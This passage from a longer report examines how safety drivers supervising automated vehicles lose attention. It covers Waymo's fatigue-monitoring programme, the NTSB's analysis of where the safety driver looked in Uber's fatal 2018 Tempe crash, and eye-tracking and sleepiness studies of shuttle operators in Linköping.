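| Slightly drowsy | Slower blinks, longer and less alert glances |
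| Moderately drowsy | Rubbing the face or eyes, restlessness, staring at a fixed point |
| Very drowsy | Eyelids closed for 2 seconds or longer, eyes rolling upward or sideways |
| Extremely drowsy | Eyelids closed for over 4 seconds, inactivity, large movements when dozing off or waking |

At 25 mph, a car travels about 22 metres in 2 seconds and 45 metres in 4. By the time a specialist counts as very drowsy, the car has travelled at least 22 metres with nobody watching the road. To prevent this, a supervisor has to act when the specialist is moderately drowsy, but the signs at that level are ambiguous. For example, people also rub their eyes when they have hay fever.

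### How reliable are the ratings?

Human ratings of drowsiness agree fairly well with other measures, at least in a simulator. In *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness*, Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues (2023) had three experienced raters score videos of 17 people in their twenties driving on a dull simulated expressway at night. As each driver became sleepier, the raters' scores rose along with the driver's own KSS ratings (a correlation of about 0.76), the time the driver's eyes were closed (0.79) and the driver's weaving in the lane (0.86).

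Waymo's raters have a harder job than those in the experiment, because they watch live video and have to decide quickly. Each score in the experiment averaged 180 judgements, from three people who each rated 60 five-second clips. The researchers also analysed only people who had become very sleepy at some points and not at others, which makes a strong correlation more likely, and they excluded people who wore glasses.

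In *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving*, Anund, Fors and colleagues (2013) had observers in the back seat rate the sleepiness of 24 drivers on a Swedish motorway before lunch, after lunch and at night. The observers' ratings, based on facial expression and body movement, also matched the drivers' own. But Uchiyama and colleagues point out that the observers could hear the drivers rate themselves, which may have influenced the observers' ratings.

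Waymo uses the raters to check and improve its software, which is common practice. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, for example, used five people's ratings as the correct answers for its camera system. But software that learns from human raters will tend to make the same mistakes they do. Both may rate a specialist who is daydreaming with open eyes as alert, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. Waymo also suggests comparing the software's results with the specialists' own ratings, which is a more independent check.

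### Tasks in the car

Specialists can comment on the drive, label objects or rate the car's driving whenever they like. When they have done little of this for a while, the car gives them a spoken task. The task may be a question about the driving conditions, which the specialist answers by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. Missing a task can lead to a second task, and missing that one can lead to a call from support staff, a live video check or an alarm.

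*Systems And Methods For Detecting And Dynamically Mitigating Driver Fatigue* (Hutchings, Mercay and colleagues, 2020), a Waymo patent application, gives an example in which the car sets a task after 20 minutes or 10 miles without any interaction, and the driver has ten seconds to respond. At 25 mph in a city, the car reaches the 20-minute limit first. At 60 mph on a freeway, it covers 10 miles in ten minutes, so tasks come twice as often on the duller road. Waymo's actual settings may differ.

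The software can also delay a task until the car has crossed an intersection or is waiting at a red light. Specialists may ignore any task when they need to focus on the road. The software can't easily distinguish someone who ignores two tasks because of an erratic cyclist from someone who has nodded off, but the video should show which happened.

Waymo varies the timing of the tasks and requires specialists to understand a request before they press anything, so that they don't answer out of habit, as train drivers did with their pedals. That probably helps, although pressing "volume up" when a voice asks for it takes little thought. A specialist who answers correctly is awake and listening, but may not be watching the road.

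The patent application also describes a camera system that compares where drivers look with where they should be looking, given the planned route and nearby objects. This could detect someone who stares straight ahead while the car turns across a bicycle lane, which an eyelid measure would miss.

Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks increase alertness only briefly, which is why the car sets them repeatedly. A later test-track experiment, *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, also found a short-term benefit. Near the end of a monotonous automated drive, 25 people had a two-minute conversation with an AI voice agent and 15 did not. Both groups reported similar sleepiness beforehand, but the group that talked to the agent reported less afterwards. But they gave this rating only about a minute after the conversation ended, and some were still yawning and blinking slowly.

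One participant touched the steering wheel when the voice first spoke, before realising that it wasn't a request to take over. A safety driver could make the same mistake, so routine tasks and urgent warnings should sound very different.

Better takeovers would be stronger evidence than lower sleepiness ratings. The test-track paper cites simulator research by Mahajan and colleagues in which a voice agent spoke to people every three minutes. In a follow-up, participants with the agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully. But the agent engaged people much more often than Waymo's occasional tasks do, and these participants didn't have to watch the road throughout.

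### A second alert after a handover

When a specialist takes control, the car gives an alert to confirm it. A specialist can also switch the ADS off by accident, for instance by touching the accelerator when the car hits a pothole. If the specialist then does nothing, the car gives a second alert. If there is still no response, it can notify support staff.

The software checks the car's speed, whether the specialist was active before and after the change, and whether they used a button or a pedal. It can skip the second alert in an emergency, when another noise might distract someone who is already steering.

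This measure addresses what happened in Mountain View, but it might not have prevented the crash, because that driver had already slept through two sounds. Support staff would also have had little time to help, since a car at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second. It would be safer for the ADS to keep steering until it is clear that the specialist wants control. However, as Favaro and colleagues discuss, any delay also slows down a specialist who is trying to avoid a collision.

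### Training, shifts and breaks

New specialists learn about the causes and signs of fatigue and work with a second specialist before they qualify to drive alone. Waymo warns against the reduced training that some industry guidance allows for people who test late-stage prototypes. A better prototype gives its supervisor less to do, which may increase the risk of fatigue.

Waymo advises employers who have to change start times to move them later, for example by two hours a day, because people tend to sleep better than when shifts move earlier. Specialists can take a break when they feel tired, and the employer can offer them one after a worrying video rating or poor responses to the tasks. An employer can also move tired specialists to work off the road, so those who report fatigue don't necessarily have to go home.

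Waymo doesn't recommend a maximum shift length or a fixed interval between breaks, whereas the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours. Flexible breaks suit people who notice that they are tired and are willing to stop. The driver in Mountain View was free to take a break. Fixed breaks would also cover people who don't notice that they are tired, and an employer could easily offer both.

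### One shift through the system

The following shift is fictional and uses the patent application's example settings. Dana started work at 2 p.m. yesterday and starts at 4 p.m. today. She rates her sleepiness as 3 and sets off alone. In city traffic she often comments on what the car is doing, so the system doesn't give her any tasks.

At 8 p.m. the route takes Dana onto a quiet freeway at 60 mph. After ten minutes without a comment, a voice asks her to press "volume up", and she does within three seconds. At 8:20 she misses the next task and then presses the wrong button in the follow-up. The system alerts a dispatcher, who looks at the video, sees her rubbing her eyes and calls to suggest a break. She says she'll stop at the next services.

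At 8:31 Dana's eyelids close for 2 seconds. The camera system sounds a tone, vibrates her seat and sends a clip to three raters, who all judge her very drowsy. A supervisor tells her to leave the freeway and park. After a 20-minute walk she rates herself 7, so a colleague collects the car and she spends the rest of the shift labelling images in the office.

The system detected Dana's fatigue late. Between 8:10 and 8:20 she may have been looking at the road without taking much in, and the car would have travelled 10 miles before anything tested her. It then travelled more than 50 metres while her eyes were shut. The dispatcher could have prevented that by making the break compulsory after two failed tasks, though this would also have caused some unnecessary stops.

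### Why a second person isn't enough

Waymo added a second specialist to night shifts after the 2018 crash, but Favaro and colleagues report several problems with relying on that person to spot fatigue. The second specialist faces forward in the next seat and can't see the driver's face properly. They may also be busy with other work, and if their only job is to watch the driver, they may get drowsy themselves.

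Social pressure makes this worse. In Waymo's discussions with specialists, some took pride in not showing fatigue in front of a colleague, and they were reluctant to report people they felt close to. They tended to time their breaks to suit their partner. They also relied on their partner to notice when they were tired, and so took less responsibility for noticing it themselves. Waymo gives no figures for these behaviours.

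Laboratory research supports the last point. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people did other tasks while checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. People who shared the job and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two partners did no better than one person working alone.

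The problem went away when people expected feedback on their own performance. Each person then monitored about as well as someone working alone, and two people together found more than one person did. So a company with two-person crews should measure each person's performance separately. Waymo's in-car tasks could do this for the driver, but the second specialist would need something similar.

A second person may be better at preventing fatigue than at detecting it. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* cites an experiment by Bier and colleagues in which having a co-driver delayed fatigue. A safety driver who worked alone for ten or eleven hours at a time told Quartz that it was hard to stay focused without anyone to talk to. Waymo's objections apply mainly to the second person's role as a lookout. They don't show that one specialist with a camera is as safe as two with a camera, although employing one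 costs much less.

### What Waymo hasn't published

Favaro and colleagues don't report how often Waymo's specialists become drowsy, how many of those cases the cameras and raters catch, or how many false alarms there are. They also don't compare fatigue before and after Waymo introduced any of the measures. They say more research is needed to validate several of the methods for this kind of work. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022) reports that Waymo still urged the rest of the industry to adopt such a programme.

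The programme also deals mostly with fatigue, while much of the worst behaviour in the Google trial was deliberate, such as picking up a phone or searching for a laptop. Waymo says that companies should ban personal devices during supervision, and its raters can flag phone use. But the programme barely addresses the complacency that probably led the Google employees to think it was safe to look away.

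Waymo should have plenty of data from the tens of millions of test miles that BGR mentions. Even 20 million miles at an average of 25 mph would be 800,000 hours in the car, although some of that was probably manual driving. Outsiders know less about how often these drivers get drowsy than about how they get hurt, because workplace records cover injuries.

A simple count of fatigue events would be hard to interpret. A company that installs cameras will find more drowsy drivers than before, even if fewer people are drowsy. Response times to the in-car tasks would be a better measure, because Waymo could set the same tasks before and after a change. For instance, it could give half its night crews a fixed break every two hours and see whether they miss fewer tasks late in the shift than the other half.

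## The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car, and a television show was streaming on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, studied the car's data and video of Vasquez's face. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is probably the most detailed public account of where a paid safety driver looked during a drive.

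### The route and the shift

Uber's test loop was 11.2 miles long and ran partly through downtown Tempe. Vasquez had driven it 73 times with the automated driving system (ADS) on, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* states that she had spent 152 hours in autonomous mode since Uber hired her in June 2017. Her three weeks of training included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. She was therefore much better prepared than the volunteers in Google's staff trial.

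Vasquez's regular shift ran from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., Friday to Monday, but on the day of the crash she started at 7:30 p.m. She had got home from the previous shift at 3:15 a.m., had about seven hours to sleep, and then drove more than 200 miles to Tucson and back to visit her family. The NTSB reviewed interviews, phone records and witness accounts and found no evidence of fatigue. This evidence is rather weak, because someone with seven hours to sleep may sleep for much less. But she had been driving for only about 45 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, so stricter rules on breaks would not have prevented the crash.

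About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the dashboard tablet and switched the ADS back on. She could evidently respond to an alert, but her job was to monitor the road. The video shows that she spent much of the trip looking elsewhere.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg, roughly 107 metres ahead. The ADS data and the video together give this sequence:

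| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
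| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, though the company had trained its drivers to expect them.

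Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the software gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not merely to make the impact less severe.

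Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. In the 1.2 seconds that remained:

speed lost = ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph

By the time the software detected an emergency, its braking limits had made a serious collision unavoidable unless the driver intervened. Braking within those limits would have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg from 39 mph to about 35.

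### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the bend before the crash site, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 74 metres ahead and had just entered the lane next to the car's.

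This estimate looks cautious. The NTSB assumed that because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, the driver had to start braking 2.1 seconds before the impact. But a braking car covers less ground in that time than one that keeps its speed. From 44 mph, at the braking force that police measured on that road, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, which it covered in about 1.1 seconds without braking. A driver who was braking fully by about 1.1 seconds before the impact would just have stopped in time.

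Vasquez looked up about 1 second before impact, too late to stop even if she had reacted instantly. If her last look down had lasted 2 seconds instead of 5, she would have looked up about 4 seconds before impact.

Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's footage, where Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before the collision. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so this distance is a maximum, but nothing blocked the view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds before the collision.

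Police also judged that the crash was avoidable. They calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 44 metres before the impact point and stopped 13 metres short of Herzberg, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about AI failures.

Neither calculation accounts for a supervisor who sees the hazard but waits for the car to deal with it, as some drivers apparently did on the Swedish test track. Vasquez would have had a good chance of stopping if she had been watching.

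### Where she looked during the trip

Police and the NTSB analysed the video of Vasquez's face. Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice* (2018) quotes the police count of how many times she looked down, and Good Morning America gives the total time she spent looking down. Courthouse News reports when police thought she looked up.

| | Police | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
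| Time in motion analysed | 21 min 48 s | 31.5 min |
| Time looking down | 6 min 47 s (31%) | About 10.7 min (34%) |
| Looks down | 204, including 166 in motion | 23 in nearly three minutes before the crash |
| Length of last look down | 5.3 s | About 5 s |
| Looked up before impact | 0.5 s | About 1 s |

The totals differ mainly because the two analyses covered different amounts of driving. The NTSB included all the time the car was moving on public roads. The police analysis covered nine video clips and 11.8 miles, slightly more than one loop, so it probably left out much of the first loop. If both analyses counted downward looks the same way, and the clips fall within the period the NTSB analyzed, Vasquez looked down for about 40% of the driving that the police left out.

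The two teams differ by only half a second on when she looked up. This may be because they judged the start of an eye movement on video differently, and the NTSB gives only approximate times. Both teams put the start of the last look at about 6 seconds before impact.

The police figures imply that she looked down about once every eight seconds while the car was moving, for about 2.5 seconds on average. When ordinary Swedish drivers switched repeatedly between the road and something else, their typical look away lasted about 0.8 seconds. The NTSB timed her longest look down at 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. It came one loop before the crash, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg.

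The NTSB counted 23 times that the safety driver looked down just before the crash. Seven of these looks lasted at least 3 seconds and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds, so the look that preceded the collision was not unusual for her. If she looked down for a third of the time, about one in three failures that came without warning would have begun while she wasn't watching.

The NTSB counted only looks towards the bottom of the centre console, so its 34% does not include mirror checks. The American owners of cars with partial automation, the closest comparison, spent 10.7% of their time looking at things unrelated to driving. Vasquez spent about three times that share looking down at the console.

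### How investigators established phone use

About 15 minutes before the drive began, the video shows Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. No camera showed the phone's screen during the drive, but she repeatedly looked towards that spot, and police noted that she sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh as she did so.

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information from the automated driving system (ADS). But the tablet's records show that she hadn't touched it since re-engaging the ADS 19 minutes earlier, and that it had displayed nothing requiring a response. She could have read it without touching it, but she was looking below it.

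Police then sent warrants to three video services. Gizmodo reported that YouTube and Netflix said the driver hadn't been actively watching anything on their platforms. Hulu confirmed that her account had streamed the singing contest *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., a period that included the crash at 9:58.

The streaming record, where the safety driver looked and how her face reacted are together strong evidence that she was watching the programme, and the NTSB also concluded that she was. The streaming record alone shows only that the programme was playing.

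### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors. Three were Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

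Uber's cars already had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company called its reviews random spot-checks, yet told investigators that they were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine.

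Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative rather than on whether she watched the road.

At the rate police counted on the night of the crash, a randomly chosen five-minute clip would show the driver looking down nearly 40 times. Nobody knows whether she behaved like this on other nights, but if she did, supervisors could probably have found out by watching a single clip instead of whole shifts.

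Uber had also stopped sending two people in each car. When Vasquez joined, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave that task to the driver, who recorded events on the new tablet with one or two touches. The change let the company run more test cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two drivers per car.

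In an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the former Uber operator Ian Bennett said it was easy to become complacent without a second person, especially once the car had gone months without a serious mistake. Waymo later argued that a colleague in the passenger seat is poorly placed to notice fatigue. A colleague would notice a television show on a phone much more easily, and most people would be embarrassed to watch one in front of a colleague.

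The new arrangement also gave the driver conflicting instructions. Lina Karam, an engineering professor at Arizona State University, told KJZZ (2018) that Uber relied on the operator to be attentive but also required them to monitor data, which takes attention away from the road. Her criticism of the job is sound, but the tablet records suggest that monitoring data played no direct part in this crash.

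Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever the ADS was driving. It said that the two radars could interfere with each other and that there was no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its systems on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly.

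In Volvo's simulations, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, about 1.5 seconds before Vasquez looked up. She had responded to the earlier alert, so this one might well have made her look up too.

### Driver or company?

Vasquez used a phone deliberately. She began streaming "The Voice" at about the time the car left for the public road, so it can't have been a reaction to a long, dull drive. She knew the rule against phone use, and posters next to the drivers' lounge repeated it. An Uber spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the company also stressed the rule throughout training (*Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed 'The Voice' just before deadly Arizona crash*, 2018).

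The Phoenix New Times reported in June 2018 that police had told a judge there was probable cause to believe Vasquez had committed manslaughter. The local county attorney had passed the case to prosecutors in Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, and they hadn't decided whether to charge her when the article was published.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB named the driver as the probable cause and the company as merely a contributor, even though the agency explains in the same report that people lose vigilance when they supervise a reliable system. He argues that the driver's loss of vigilance was inevitable after dozens of uneventful trips round the same loop. He also criticises police for judging Vasquez by data from people driving ordinary cars, when many studies show that people supervising automation perform worse.

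His criticism of the police calculation is fair, since someone who supervises a car may be slower to act than someone who is driving it. But his argument about vigilance better explains why a supervisor's mind would wander than why Vasquez would start a television show before the drive. Complacency is a more plausible explanation. If Vasquez had learned from 73 trips that the car could manage without her, using the phone may have seemed harmless. The NTSB likewise called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was predictable and avoidable.

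Part of the dispute comes from the term "probable cause". By law the NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and civil courts can't use its report as evidence in a damages claim. Naming the driver first in the probable cause doesn't mean she was more to blame than Uber.

Vasquez and Uber were both responsible. Vasquez broke a rule that she understood, while Uber's test programme relied on one driver's obedience to that rule as the main protection against a fatal crash and did little to check whether drivers obeyed it. Uber's failure matters more for preventing other crashes because it affected all 254 of its drivers in Tempe, and dismissing one distracted driver would have left the others doing the same job with as little supervision.

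### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash. It started again in December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, with different rules for its drivers:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Time limit | 10 hours of driving | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift |
| Compulsory break | After 4.5 hours at most | After 2 hours |
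| Attention checks | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | Live camera with a chime and a report to a supervisor |
| Phone rule | Part of a longer policy booklet | Separate policy that each driver signs |
| Fatigue | One reminder memo to supervisors | Formal policy and training |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off | On |

The passenger-seat operator took over the tablet, so the driver only had to supervise. Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own units. It also stopped suppressing braking in emergencies and programmed the ADS to expect people to cross outside crosswalks.

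The live camera is the most relevant change, given how Vasquez behaved. It sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, so it should have caught her 26.5-second look and probably the 6.9-second one. But 16 of her 23 looks down shortly before the crash lasted less than 3 seconds, and a system with that threshold could miss all 16. Tracking repeated looks, or the total time the driver looks away from the road, would catch this behaviour sooner.

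The NTSB said that the second operator and the camera "begin" to address the oversight problems. Uber made all these changes while also moving to slower, simpler driving, so even a perfect safety record afterwards couldn't show which changes worked.

### Guidance and rules for safety drivers

Industry guidance for test drivers existed before the crash. SAE International's J3018, first issued in 2015, covered their training and oversight and advised developers to move to more complex roads in stages. It contained no performance criteria or test procedures. In 2020, SAE published newer guidance for drivers on board test vehicles.

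The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 guide is close to Uber's revised rules. It suggests breaks every two hours, a ban on personal devices and a co-driver for early testing. Uber had already banned phones before the crash, so a ban helps only if the company also checks that drivers follow it.

The NTSB also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA would evaluate each assessment, including whether the company monitored its drivers' attention adequately. In 2019 these assessments were voluntary, and sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. According to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*, NHTSA replied that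 it would carefully review the recommendations.

The NTSB also told Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety, which the company expected to take four to five years. It asked Arizona to require each developer to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

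State rules varied widely when the NTSB published its report in 2019. California required a permit, special training for safety drivers, and a driver who was either in control or actively monitoring the car. Pennsylvania asked developers how they would deal with fatigue and inattention, in guidance that officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced. Developers testing above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front or a single driver with enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied and were using two people.

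By late 2019, Arizona had added no requirements for cars with a safety driver on board. A company could still test there as Uber had on the night of the crash, with one person in the car and no plan for keeping that person attentive.

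## Shuttle safety operators in Linköping, 2021–2023

Researchers in Linköping, Sweden, have measured safety operators on ordinary working days, whereas the Tempe investigation covered one safety driver on one night, after a fatal crash. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of the eight bus drivers who supervised automated shuttles in Linköping. In 2021 the researchers recorded where the operators looked and how sleepy they became during one afternoon shift. In 2023 they followed the operators' sleep, sleepiness and stress for 62 days. Seven of the eight took part in both studies.

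### The shuttles and their operators

The shuttles cover a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a nearby suburb, at no more than about 13 km/h (8 mph). Laser sensors scan the surroundings, and the closer an unexpected object is, the harder the shuttle brakes. Leaves, dust and snow can also trigger emergency braking.

The operators had driven buses for nearly 17 years on average, and the shuttle manufacturers gave them four days of additional training. They worked for Transdev, which also employs some of Waymo's specialists. The operators spent about 60% of their working days on the shuttles, where they could take short breaks whenever they needed them, and the rest on city buses or trams.

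Anund, Weidel and colleagues (2021) note in *Säkerhetsförare på autonoma bussar*, the original Swedish report on the 2021 study, that companies applying for permits to run automated shuttles often list the safety operator as the only safeguard in their risk analysis.

### Deciding in advance where operators should look

The operators wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers hand-coded every glance at six places on the route. For each place, they listed in advance the directions in which an operator needed to look, then checked whether the operator had looked there. They therefore didn't count all time spent looking away from the road ahead as inattention.

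A direction counted as necessary if, for example, the shuttle had to give way to traffic from that side. It counted as useful if the law doesn't require operators to check it but checking it could make the ride smoother or protect other people. All other directions counted as irrelevant.

Operators often had to look behind them because the shuttles braked suddenly. A car following too closely may hit the shuttle when it stops. An overtaking car can also cause a hard stop by cutting in too tightly or stirring up sand that the sensors detect, and people on board may fall.

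At one of the six places, the shuttle leaves a bus stop, passes a zebra crossing, gives way at a junction and turns right across a cycle lane. This takes about 38 seconds. The table shows how often operators passed through each part without looking in every necessary direction at least once.

| Part of the manoeuvre | Missed on the first drive | Missed on the second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the stop | Ahead 4%, behind 43%, right 39% | Ahead 4%, behind 33%, right 17% |
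| Giving way and turning right | Ahead 13%, right 43%, left 22% | Ahead 21%, right 25%, left 38% |
| Crossing the cycle lane | Ahead 0%, behind 79% | Ahead 0%, behind 67% |

Suppose an operator looks ahead, behind and at the stop before the shuttle leaves. At the junction she looks ahead and to the right and glances at her phone, but never looks left. The researchers would record one missed look and one irrelevant glance. If she had looked left for half a second, they would have recorded no missed look, even if a cyclist had appeared a moment later.

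Eight operators each drove three laps per drive, so each percentage is based on at most 24 passes. On the first drive, operators didn't look right at the junction on 43% of passes, or about ten. The fall to 25% on the second drive could easily be chance.

The two shuttle models also handle this junction differently. The EasyMile stops unless the operator confirms that the way is clear, so confirming without looking bypasses a safeguard. The Navya stops only if it detects something nearby, so an operator who doesn't look relies entirely on its sensors. Five operators drove the EasyMile and three the Navya, but neither publication reports missed looks by model.

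### Tall grass and the shuttle's screen

The operators spent about a tenth of their time at this junction looking at the shuttle's screen. Anund and colleagues explain that tall grass beside the road often made the shuttle brake hard there. The screen shows what the sensors detect, so operators of the EasyMile checked it for grass and slowed the shuttle themselves before it could brake hard.

This was sensible, but it took the operators' eyes off the junction. The map also updated too slowly and covered too short a distance to help them watch other vehicles. Cutting the grass might have improved their attention more than extra training.

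### What the operators missed

Across all six places, operators looked forward for 43% of the time, at the shuttle's screen for 5% and at a phone for 3%. They spent most of the remaining time looking to the sides and rear. Ordinary drivers on highways look ahead far more, but 43% isn't necessarily too low for a shuttle on a campus full of cyclists. Ahlström and Anund concluded from earlier trials with bus drivers that software that detects distraction by checking whether drivers look at the centre of the road will fail in city driving, because drivers often need to look to the sides.

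More worryingly, operators failed on average to look behind in 58% of the cases where the researchers considered it necessary, to the right in 38%, to the left in 21% and ahead in only about 3%. The rate of missed looks behind ranged from 27% at one bus stop to 94% on a main road. At a crossing of the university's busiest route for pedestrians and cyclists, operators did not look right in about 60% of passes.

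Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have relied too much on the shuttle or found it hard to stay attentive. The operators may also have watched the sides and mirrors with their peripheral vision, which the glasses can't measure. However, peripheral vision is poor at picking out detail in a small mirror.

Operators may also have missed these looks for reasons unrelated to automation. The researchers didn't record the same people driving an ordinary bus along the route. Experienced bus drivers might skip some of these looks too, or the researchers' list might be stricter than safe driving requires. Without that comparison, the missed looks are weak evidence of complacency.

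Phone use was concentrated at one bus stop, where it took up about 10% of the time. Ahlström and colleagues interpret this as operators saving their phones for an easy moment. But in 26% to 33% of cases, operators at that stop didn't look to the right, where people might be waiting. The shuttles carried no passengers in 2021 because of the pandemic, which may explain both habits. Operators did some of their work tasks on the phone, though Anund and colleagues say the operators didn't usually use it for anything related to driving.

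The coded places took up about three and a half minutes of a 20-minute lap, and 3% of that time is about six seconds of phone use. The researchers chose these places because they demanded attention, so operators may well have used their phones more on the rest of the route.

### Would they have intervened in time?

At 13 km/h, a shuttle travels about 7 metres in two seconds. The car in Tempe, at 44 mph (71 km/h), would have travelled 39 metres. A shuttle operator who looks away for two seconds therefore has a much better chance of recovering. The shuttle also usually brakes too much rather than too little.

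The project's members couldn't determine whether the missed looks affect operators' ability to intervene, according to *Safety driver's capability to act*, their summary for Vinnova, the Swedish agency that funded the 2021 study. Nothing went wrong during the recordings. At other times, according to Ahlström and colleagues, shuttles ran red lights and hit obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, so operators evidently didn't always step in.

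Anund and colleagues are particularly concerned about a shuttle failing to stop where it normally does, and they doubt that every operator would react in time. If the shuttles braked less readily, fewer people would fall and operators could watch the street instead of the screen. But operators would also have to catch more of the real hazards themselves, and the 2021 study gives little reason to assume they could.

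### Sleepiness during one afternoon

The operators rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) every five minutes, and electrodes recorded their blinks and heartbeats. Each drive consisted of three laps without a break. The first drive took place between 1:30 and 3 p.m. and the second between 4:30 and 6 p.m.

The operators became slightly sleepier as each drive went on. Over 50 minutes, the fitted trends amount to:

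- one extra point on the KSS (0.02 per minute);
- blinks about 12 milliseconds longer (0.25 per minute), or roughly 10%;
- a heart rate about four beats per minute slower (0.08 per minute).

Sleepiness still stayed low. The average rating was about 3.7 in both drives, between "alert" and "rather alert", and no rating was above 7. If ratings kept rising at the same rate, an operator who started at 3 would reach about 5.4 after two hours. Nobody tested that, because each drive lasted only about an hour.

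The two drives were also only three hours apart, with a break between them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the end of a ten-hour shift. Blinks were slightly longer in the second drive, but the difference was significant only in the 2025 analysis. Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues had already found that partial automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night, so low sleepiness on a May afternoon was unsurprising. Giving a rating every five minutes probably also helped keep the operators awake.

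One operator was much sleepier than the rest, probably because of long, demanding shifts in the days before. This operator reported less sleepiness in the second drive than in the first, but their blinks showed no improvement. Anund and colleagues suggest that this person may have underestimated their sleepiness. A company that relies on self-ratings to decide who can continue, as Waymo partly does, could miss someone like this.

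Seven of the eight operators said that staying awake took at least as much effort on an ordinary bus as on the shuttle, and two said that they nearly fell asleep on ordinary buses two to four times a week. By contrast, the NASA simulator experiments found that supervising made people sleepier than driving. But the operators' bus work may have involved earlier starts, later finishes or fewer breaks, so the two jobs may not be directly comparable.

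### Two months of sleep

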